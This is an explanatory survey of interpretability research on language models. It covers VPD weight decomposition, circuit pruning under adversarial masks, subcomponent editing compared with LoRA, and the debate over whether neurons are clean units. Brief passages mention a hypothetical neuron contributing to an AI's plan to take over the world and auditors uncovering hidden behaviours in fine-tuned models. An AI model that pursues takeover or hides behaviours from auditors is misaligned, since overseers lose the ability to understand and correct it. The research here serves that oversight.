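Write a_c = v_c · x for the activation of subcomponent c, where x is the input to its matrix. The attribution from an earlier subcomponent c′ to c is

attr(c′ → c) = (∂a_c / ∂a_c′)* × a_c′ × g_c′

The derivative measures how sensitive a_c is to a small change in a_c′. Multiplying it by a_c′ estimates how much c′ contributes on this input. The last factor, the causal importance of c′, removes subcomponents that respond to the input but don't matter to the output.

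The star means the gradient cannot pass through any other subcomponent. Suppose a_c′ is 2 and g_c′ is 1. Raising a_c′ by one unit raises a_c by 0.5 directly. It also raises a third subcomponent's activation by 3, and each unit of that increase raises a_c by 0.4. The ordinary derivative is 0.5 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.7, which gives an attribution of 3.4. Stopping the gradient at the third subcomponent leaves 0.5, so the attribution is 1. The indirect influence still appears in the graph, as one connection into the third subcomponent and another out of it.

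Direct connections can skip layers, because the residual stream carries every layer's output forward. They can also link different tokens, since a key or value subcomponent at one token can affect an attention output at a later token.

### Pruning a graph for one prediction

Even a short prompt involves hundreds of subcomponents, and many of them have nothing to do with the prediction of interest. To find the ones that do, Bushnaq and colleagues freeze the decomposition and learn new importances for a single prompt:

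1. Take the importances that VPD predicts for the prompt. The candidates are the subcomponents with an importance above zero, counted separately at each token.
2. Run the model with masks based on the current importances. Some masks are random, and others come from a four-step adversarial search.
3. Adjust the importances to make the chosen next token more probable while keeping as few subcomponents as possible.
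4. After a few thousand repetitions, keep the subcomponents that still have an importance above zero, and calculate the attributions between them.

For the word "her" after "The princess lost", the loss is

−0.5 log p_random(her) − 0.5 log p_adversarial(her) + 0.09 L_importance

During training, VPD keeps the adversarial search from exploiting noise by making it use the same mask values on many passages. That isn't possible with a single prompt, so here the search sets the masks only for the candidate subcomponents, and the rest get random masks.

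For comparison, the team also pruned graphs without random or adversarial masks. That version uses the importances themselves as masks, so a subcomponent with zero importance is always fully off.

### "The princess lost her crown"

The four-layer model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Pruning against the adversarial search leaves 150 subcomponents, and the two largest contributions to "her" come from separate pathways.

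One pathway carries information about gender. Two MLP subcomponents in layer 0 respond to "princess", and attention in layer 3 copies the result to the next token, "lost". The query and key subcomponents involved are active almost everywhere, so the model seems to use a general mechanism for attending to the previous token. Removing the layer 3 output subcomponent from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". The other pathway starts from the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely through the layer 2 MLP.

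These pathways are easy to follow, but one layer 0 subcomponent in the best-known circuit is polysemantic even after decomposition. It responds to female names and text about women, but also to various other contexts, some of them scientific.

Pruning without the adversarial search leaves only six subcomponents, almost exactly the main ones in the two pathways. The probability of "her" depends heavily on what happens to the rest:

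| Masks | 150 subcomponents | 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Importances used as masks | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random masks | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial masks | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

With everything else off, the six subcomponents make "her" more likely than the full model does. They also give "her" a probability of 0.895 on "The lady lost", though random masks reduce this to 0.275. A four-step search over the supposedly unimportant subcomponents is enough to eliminate the prediction, so these results alone don't show that the six produce the prediction while the others only interfere with it. Pruning with random masks alone leaves 14 subcomponents, which fail in the same way.

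### Why a sufficient circuit can be unfaithful

The six subcomponents can produce "her", but they don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. This is the same problem as with the cancelling pieces described for VPD. If one mechanism favours "his" and another counteracts it when the subject is female, removing both leaves "her" as the top prediction, so both look irrelevant.

Something similar may happen with pronouns. The adversarially pruned graph for "The prince lost his crown" has 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same tokens in the princess graph, which has 150. Pruning without the adversarial search again leaves six. Four of these form the gender pathway, and they respond in both male and female contexts, but more often in male ones. When the model runs the princess prompt with the prince's six subcomponents, it predicts "his". Bushnaq and colleagues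 suggest that the model may predict male pronouns by default unless something counteracts them.

The 150 subcomponents don't fully account for the prediction either. A short search still lowers the probability of "her" to 0.443, and a longer one might lower it further. Without the search, the subcomponents give "her" a probability of 1.000, far above the model's own 0.586. The pruning loss rewards a high probability for "her", so keeping subcomponents that lower that probability doesn't reduce the loss. The team describes an alternative that matches the model's whole distribution at that token, but the case studies don't use it.

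The true number could also be smaller than 150. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that all 150 probably play some role, since pruning would otherwise have removed them, but some may remain only because the search exploited noise on this one prompt. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that six is too few, but much weaker evidence that 150 is right.

### Closing a bracket

In the second case, the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to ">" after the prompt "< u , v". The adversarially pruned graph has 158 subcomponents, while the graph pruned without the adversarial search has 14. Those 14 subcomponents predict ">" correctly when the importances are used as the masks, but fail completely under adversarial masks.

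In the 158-piece graph, attention in layers 1, 2 and 3 carries information forward from the opening bracket. Layer 1 uses the recent-token and syntax-boundary mechanisms described in the previous section. The information it moves to "v" helps trigger a more specific query for an opening delimiter in layer 2. Two later MLP subcomponents seem to select the angle bracket specifically. Removing both from the full model lowers the probability of ">" to 0.046 and makes other closing delimiters more likely.

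This case also allows a check without an adversarial search. Removing layer 1's attention-output subcomponents at "v" from the full model lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the graph, with the importances as masks, leaves the probability at about 1.000, so simple masking would suggest that the model doesn't need them.

The drop to 0.015 looks more like general disruption, since the model's top prediction became the end-of-document marker, at only 0.056. It therefore doesn't prove that layer 1 carries the bracket information. Removing layer 2's attention-output subcomponents has a more specific effect, lowering ">" to 0.02 but raising ")" from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicts a closing bracket but no longer identifies the correct kind.

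### Other ways of finding circuits

Many methods look for circuits by learning which parts of a network they can switch off while preserving its performance on a task. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in any such method that lacks an adversarial search. They wrote in their forum announcement, *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, that this casts some doubt on most circuits in the literature. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a few prompts in one small model, but there is independent evidence for it.

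Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which most weights are zero, then pruned them to find small circuits for particular tasks. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work on two-layer models. The circuits were again small and looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that they didn't match the models' real computations:

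- Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to predict "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. The circuit was over 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, predicting "she" or "he", needed about ten nodes.
- In one circuit for the sensible task, an attention head spread its attention evenly over all tokens. In the original model, the same head attended strongly to the name.
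- Another task used prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the answer is "him". Pruning used only prompts whose two names had opposite genders. Many of the resulting circuits chose the pronoun opposite to the second name, so they failed when both names had the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of those prompts.

These experiments set removed activations to zero. Replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits. The results are evidence against the pruning method, but they provide little evidence about whether sparse weights are a good idea.

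Attribution graphs made from transcoders may be less exposed to this problem, because researchers usually prune them by the size of the attributions rather than by directly optimising the model's output. But they can also hide steps, as in the earlier Copenhagen example. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model of logical operations, where a cross-layer transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations.

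Cao and colleagues used ASPD to trace a longer circuit through the weights of GPT-2 small. They scored each connection by how closely one piece's output aligns with the direction another piece reads, averaged over text on which both are active. For the earlier sentences about Mary and John, pieces that respond to repeated names were among the strongest inputs to a later head. That head steers attention away from the repeated name, "John", and its output feeds the heads that copy the correct name. This agrees with earlier research on the same heads, which gives some support for the method. But the team already knew which heads to look at, and ASPD doesn't require its pieces to remain valid under every combination of ablations.

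### Making every emoticon look surprised

If a subcomponent is a working part of the model, changing it should change the behaviour it is responsible for and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)" and "=)". They found six subcomponents in layer 2's second MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They changed what one of these subcomponents writes so that the model would predict "o" next, as in ":o".

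The subcomponent is u vᵀ. Let ô be the unit vector in the residual stream that most directly raises the score for "o". The edit leaves v alone and replaces u with −α ô, so the matrix becomes

W_new = W − (u + α ô) vᵀ

The edit has a minus sign because v · x is negative on emoticons for this subcomponent. If v · x is −2 and α is 3, the edited subcomponent writes +6 ô. The edit requires no training, and α sets its strength.

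The team compared this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small low-rank matrix to add to the existing weights. They trained LoRAs for the same matrix on 10 or 947 examples, each made up of the start of an emoticon and the 20 tokens on either side. To measure side effects, they calculated how far the edited model's predictions moved from the original's, both on those surrounding tokens and on text in general. The better method for a given probability of "o" was:

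| LoRA training set | Fewer side effects near emoticons | Fewer side effects on text in general |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | LoRA | Manual edit |
| 947 examples | LoRA | LoRA |

The manual edit therefore outperforms LoRA only when there is little training data, and only on general text. LoRA was trained to limit its effects near emoticons, which helps explain why it does better there. Some of the manual edit's side effects may come from layer 3, which also uses the edited subcomponent's output.

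Bushnaq and colleagues call the emoticon example cherry-picked, because they chose it after noticing that a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons. They also used the edited subcomponent to decide which tokens count as the start of an emoticon, so an emoticon that it misses would not count as a failure. Goodfire presents the edit as evidence that VPD finds real mechanisms in the model. It is some evidence of that, but it doesn't show that most behaviours have a subcomponent so easy to edit.

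### Other edits

In *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a Goodfire researcher tried a different edit on the same model, aiming to destroy its ability to predict German without harming its English. The researcher first used training to rescale 16 subcomponents that seemed related to German. Most of their labels mentioned foreign languages in general, and the edit often damaged French, Spanish and Italian as well.

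The researcher then kept only the one subcomponent whose label mentioned German and no other language, so training adjusted a single number. The best solutions reversed the subcomponent's sign. About four tokens of German text were enough to reduce German predictions to chance with little damage to English, while LoRAs needed 32. French and Spanish predictions were almost unaffected, even though nothing in the training protected them. Italian predictions still got worse, apparently because the subcomponent isn't purely German.

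The researcher admits that the comparison is in a sense cheating, because the decomposition had already used plenty of German text. The more useful result is that the researcher could tell from the labels which subcomponents to leave out, while a LoRA has no comparable labels.

Vigouroux and Sharkey edited their decomposed 12-layer model to change how it completed two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Programmers nearly always complete these with "np" and "pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt erased that prompt's completion and had almost no effect on other text. They then took two pairs of subcomponents, each with one subcomponent per prompt, and swapped the directions that the subcomponents in each pair write to. After the swap, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np".

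The swap is a stricter test than removal because the decomposition is not trained for it. It worked on the only two pairs tested and changed the model's predictions very little on most other text. But these pairs involve short, memorised phrases, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect a model's knowledge of the world to be harder to edit.

Cao and colleagues got a much worse result for VPD on larger models. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each matrix's output, picked one of its latents as a target, and removed the pieces of the matrix that affected the target most. They then measured how much the target changed relative to other latents, and divided this by the same measure for randomly chosen pieces. A score above 1 means the edit was more precise than a random one.

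| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder, treated as a weight decomposition | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

VPD's pieces were hard to interpret in these same single-matrix runs, so the earlier doubts about how well VPD was trained also apply here. The test also favours methods trained to reproduce activations, because its targets are directions in activation space. Even so, this is the only systematic test of editing among these experiments, and VPD's successful edits all come from small models and hand-picked behaviours.

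### Influence is not computation

An attribution graph shows how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on one prompt. It doesn't give the function that connects them, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish it from a computational graph, which would describe each step in enough detail to execute it.

A single ReLU neuron shows the difference. Suppose two subcomponents each add 1 to its input, and a subcomponent in the next matrix reads its output with a weight of 1. Compare two possible biases:

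| Bias | Output with both on | Output with one on | Attribution from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The neuron adds its inputs if its bias is 0, but responds only when both are present if its bias is −1.5. When both inputs are present, the attribution graph has the same connections for either bias, because the neuron is on and its slope is 1. Gradients can also mislead in attention, for the same reason as in APD.

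Apart from a normalisation step, the inputs to the query, key, value and first MLP matrices are sums of earlier subcomponents' outputs, so connections into these matrices are easier to trace. Connections into the attention-output matrix and the second MLP matrix are harder to trace because they pass through the attention pattern and the neurons. In principle, every subcomponent of the first MLP matrix could affect how a neuron responds to every other subcomponent.

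Bushnaq and colleagues give a reason to expect something simpler. If one MLP both recalls which city the Eiffel Tower is in and does arithmetic on the months of the year, the model's training should discourage the two circuits from interacting, because interactions would cause errors. They also suspect that subcomponents with many interactions would be hard to ablate independently, so VPD's training may select against them. The rough measurements of overlap described earlier are compatible with this, except in layer 1.

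The interpretation is still mostly manual. The team followed two pathways through the 150-piece graph and did not try to understand the rest. In the bracket graph, they examined many more subcomponents one by one, including one in layer 1 whose role they could not work out. Automatic labels helped, but the label for a main subcomponent in the pronoun pathway left out its connection with pronouns. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to automate more of this work, which they would need to do before combining explanations of single prompts into an account of the whole model.

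## The renewed case for neurons, 2025 to 2026

Researchers use weight decomposition, like sparse autoencoders before it, on the assumption that neurons are poor units of analysis. If that assumption is wrong, training a decomposition may be unnecessary, at least for MLPs. Since late 2025, researchers at several organisations have argued that neurons are much better units than previously thought.

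### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuit researchers had used the wrong numbers when comparing sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents with neurons. Those researchers had used the outputs of an MLP's second matrix, which are coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes have no special role. Arora and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Transluce, used the inputs to that matrix, which are the neurons' activations.

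Their main test was subject-verb agreement, such as completing "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". In harder versions, other words separate the subject from the verb. They estimated how much each neuron contributed on 300 pairs of sentences and kept the k neurons with the largest contributions, counting a neuron separately at each token. They then replaced every other neuron's activation with its average, and calculated two scores on 40 new pairs:

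faithfulness = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

completeness = ( m(rest) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

Here m is the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one. M is the full model, C has only the circuit intact, "rest" has everything intact except the circuit, and ∅ has nothing intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, and a completeness of 0 because the behaviour should disappear without it.

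In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. They were still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE latents under the usual method of estimating contributions, which averages gradients over several steps between two inputs. They were no longer larger under RelP, which needs only one backward pass and treats part of each nonlinearity as a constant.

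For example, Llama's MLPs use the function f(x) = x σ(x), where σ(x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. This function reaches its lowest value, −0.28, at x = −1.28. Its slope there is zero, so an ordinary gradient assigns no credit to whatever produced x. RelP fixes σ(x) at its actual value of 0.22, so the credit is −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, the function's whole output.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the SAE circuits. The SAE circuits could also include error terms for what the SAEs missed, which neurons don't need because they leave nothing out. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

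The team then repeated an experiment that Anthropic had done with a cross-layer transcoder on a different model. When Llama was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons made large contributions to its answer. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful labels, which fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, when the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

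This is good evidence that researchers don't need a learned dictionary to find small circuits. The test is weaker than the one Bushnaq and colleagues set for VPD, because it removes all the other neurons together and doesn't search for damaging combinations. The six subcomponents that predicted "her" also passed a test of this kind. The score covers only the choice between two verb forms, so a circuit could score well and still get the rest of the model's prediction wrong.

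The circuits are also hard to read. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and want principled ways to group them.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

In October 2026, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He argued that the best-known evidence for superposition was a mistake. He had helped produce much of that evidence as a co-author of *Zoom In* and the founder of OpenAI's project to label neurons with GPT-4.

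The most famous polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports Cammarata's new explanation, which is that both contain a V-shaped contour. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Simply combining cats and cars would not explain the responses to flames and pool tables. But the V shape doesn't obviously explain the cat legs that *Zoom In* also listed.

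Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread over neurons for parts of dogs. He and Chris Olah had assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from those neurons. He now says that none do, and that he knows of no other published circuit in which a feature is spread over neurons this way and then recovered.

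His broader evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but he judges that 99–100% of those in the retrained version are. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found their neurons easy to interpret at every size. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that combined unrelated things.

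The experiment on network size is the most informative, because superposition predicts more mixtures of unrelated features when neurons are scarce. It tested one family of image classifiers, and the researcher who proposed the hypothesis also judged what was legible. *Zoom In* studied the original network, so its descriptions of messy neurons could be accurate even if superposition does not explain them.

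*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, another old image classifier, neurons give less complete and less understandable explanations than the principal components of the activations. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so its architecture might explain this result too.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends during training to things related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", anyone who saw only the neuron after training might call its uses unrelated.

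Under superposition, a network could put two features on one neuron simply because they rarely occur together, and many other pairings would work equally well. Under recursive generalization, the features share a neuron because the network treats them as similar, so researchers can learn something about the network from the grouping. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and tracked the least interpretable neurons he could find. As training went on, they began responding to features similar to the ones they already detected.

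Following a neuron through training gives better evidence of how it formed than explaining it afterwards. A person can connect almost any two concepts with enough steps, so a plausible chain of associations doesn't show that the network formed the neuron that way.

### Neuron poles and the two audits

Many recent language models have gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two readings of the residual stream:

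activation = f(g · x) × (r · x)

The first factor, the gate, is never far below zero, but the second can have either sign. The neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs push the residual stream in opposite directions. These signs are the neuron's poles, and the audit of Qwen3-32B counts them separately.

In that audit, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. Hindustan Times reports that he found one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model.

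With 500 neurons, the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. Deciding what counts as one job leaves much more room for error. Cammarata calls the Qwen audit preliminary and says the percentage depends on how weak activations are treated. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The audit's tool assigned unrelated jobs to this neuron, but Cammarata found that it often detected that "boat" would come next. The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

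The 90% figure is for poles. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have a single job in only 81% of neurons, and those two jobs could differ.

### Old and new percentages

The essay contrasts these figures with the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL neurons that the 2023 project found interpretable by its most generous measure. Critics object that the old and new percentages measure different things. The older figure counts neurons for which GPT-4's label predicted more than half of the variation in activation. The newer figures count neurons that seem to have one main function, which is an easier standard to meet. A neuron could respond only to French text and still fail the old test, because the label "French text" doesn't predict how strongly it will respond to each word.

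Both figures are for GPT-2 XL, so a difference between models can't explain the rise from 1.7% to 70%. The rise must come from better tools, the easier standard, or both. Scoring the new labels by the 2023 method would show how much comes from each.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The history of the "do it yourself" neuron may justify saying it has one job, but anyone predicting when it will respond still has to know about both "iy" and "do it yourself".

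Cammarata thinks the exact count matters little and the reason things share a neuron matters more. That is reasonable for someone studying how networks learn, but the reason matters less to someone checking a model for dangerous behaviour, who needs to know everything a neuron does.

Nanda's other objection would hold even if every label were correct. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers could understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In the newspaper's example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. Researchers could not learn this from either neuron's label.

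In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

### The technical paper

Cammarata promised a technical companion, which appeared on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

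The first experiment tested how many neurons matter at once. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of each token's activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's effect came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

Tigges and colleagues then looked at how the model uses each neuron. For many inputs, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, and grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. This gives "one job" a more definite meaning than the essay does, because two texts that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

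AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote their labels. The team judged the labels in several ways:

- Given a label, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- Activations simulated from the label, for tokens on which the neuron responds strongly, repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
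- Using the labels, a model wrote texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random text rarely contains near misses, so partly wrong labels can still score high, as GPT-4's did in 2023. The simulation is a better test because it measures whether the label predicts something the model depends on, though only for strong activations. These results are more careful evidence than the essay's percentages, but they don't test the 90% figure for Qwen3-32B.

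### Sparsity in larger models

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured sparsity in 23 open models, using the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. As models in a family got larger, they needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster, so the number needed still rose:

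| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The model that Tigges and colleagues studied also looks less sparse when the count includes all its neurons. Their figure of 7.8% leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. After ranking all the neurons together, inneratom-ai found that the model needs 12% of them.

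In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert only certain tokens. When the researchers grouped tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. They had not yet repeated this test on the Goodfire model.

Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had one clear function, explaining a single token to this accuracy could involve 286,000 of them, so a complete account would take a lot of work. These results don't show that the neurons have several functions, and inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study of the 90% claim.

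### Looking at what a neuron writes

Most neuron labels describe what activates the neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the writer of the Gospel of John. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". An earlier automatic label, based on when the neuron is active, doesn't mention the name.

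Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Having to change many neurons may explain why Huang and colleagues had seen so little effect from changing one at a time.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested practical uses of neurons. Neurons chosen by their labels and outputs usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods did, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

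### Neurons as pieces of the weights

Splitting an MLP by neuron gives an exact sum of rank-one pieces. It needs no training and has no random seed, so two researchers studying the same model will always get the same pieces, whereas VPD's pieces vary considerably between runs. If neurons are also understandable, a learned decomposition is worth using only if it offers something they don't.

Even if most neurons have only one job, decomposing weights into directions could give a shorter description when a job needs many neurons. Suppose 50 neurons in the four-layer model all respond to mentions of the Eiffel Tower by reading the same direction in the residual stream. Splitting the first MLP matrix by neuron gives 50 pieces with 768 numbers each, or 38,400 in total. A single subcomponent that reads this direction and writes to all 50 neurons has 3,840 numbers. Arora and colleagues want this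 kind of grouping for their circuits.

VPD's results on that model suggest that it combines neurons. Splitting the MLP by neuron gives 6,144 pieces per layer, counting both matrices, and VPD ended with fewer live subcomponents than that in every layer, even counting those in attention. But VPD optimizes for using few pieces on each token, which doesn't make the pieces easier to understand than neurons.

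Decomposition could also split neurons that have several uses. Ignoring the gate, suppose a neuron responds to one context through the weights r_A and to another through r_B. Its row of the first matrix is r_A + r_B, and two subcomponents could represent r_A and r_B separately, although both feed the same neuron. The second matrix needs only one piece for this neuron, because the neuron always writes along the same direction. The "John" neuron might split this way, with one piece for the password tool and one for the Gospel, both leading to "John". The modes that Tigges and colleagues found would be natural candidates for such pieces.

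Neurons and subcomponents are compatible ways to describe an MLP. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so calculating the layer's output requires calculating each neuron's activation. Subcomponents can describe which signals reach a neuron together and which later computations use its output.

It is unclear which of the two gives the better account, because the existing comparisons are indirect. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE latents, while Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders. The sparsity figures are not directly comparable either, because VPD restricts attention as well as the MLPs, and the neuron experiments used other models. A 2.9% rise would take the four-layer model's loss from 2.71 to 2.79, whereas keeping only VPD's important subcomponents takes it to 2.94.

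A fair comparison would use the MLPs of one model and let both methods describe them with the same quantity of numbers. An MLP neuron in the four-layer model has 1,536 weights, so describing 250 neurons takes as many numbers as describing 100 subcomponents. Researchers could then test both sets with the same search for damaging ablations. They would need to repeat the test on a newer model, because the four-layer model is small and has no gated neurons, while the best results for neurons come from large models with gated neurons.

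For attention, the case for decomposition is much stronger because a head has no equivalent of neurons. Its value and output matrices affect the result only through their product, and for any invertible matrix R,

W_O W_V = (W_O R⁻¹)(R W_V)

One can therefore change the individual numbers inside a head without changing what the head does, so those numbers aren't natural units. The circuits that Arora and colleagues trace also treat attention patterns as fixed, so, like attribution graphs, they don't explain how those patterns form. VPD's query-key pairs address that gap, but the evidence for them comes from one layer of one small model.

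Even if every neuron had exactly one job, the residual stream would still have superposition. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons that all write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers, so most of their output directions have to overlap. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the related point that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.
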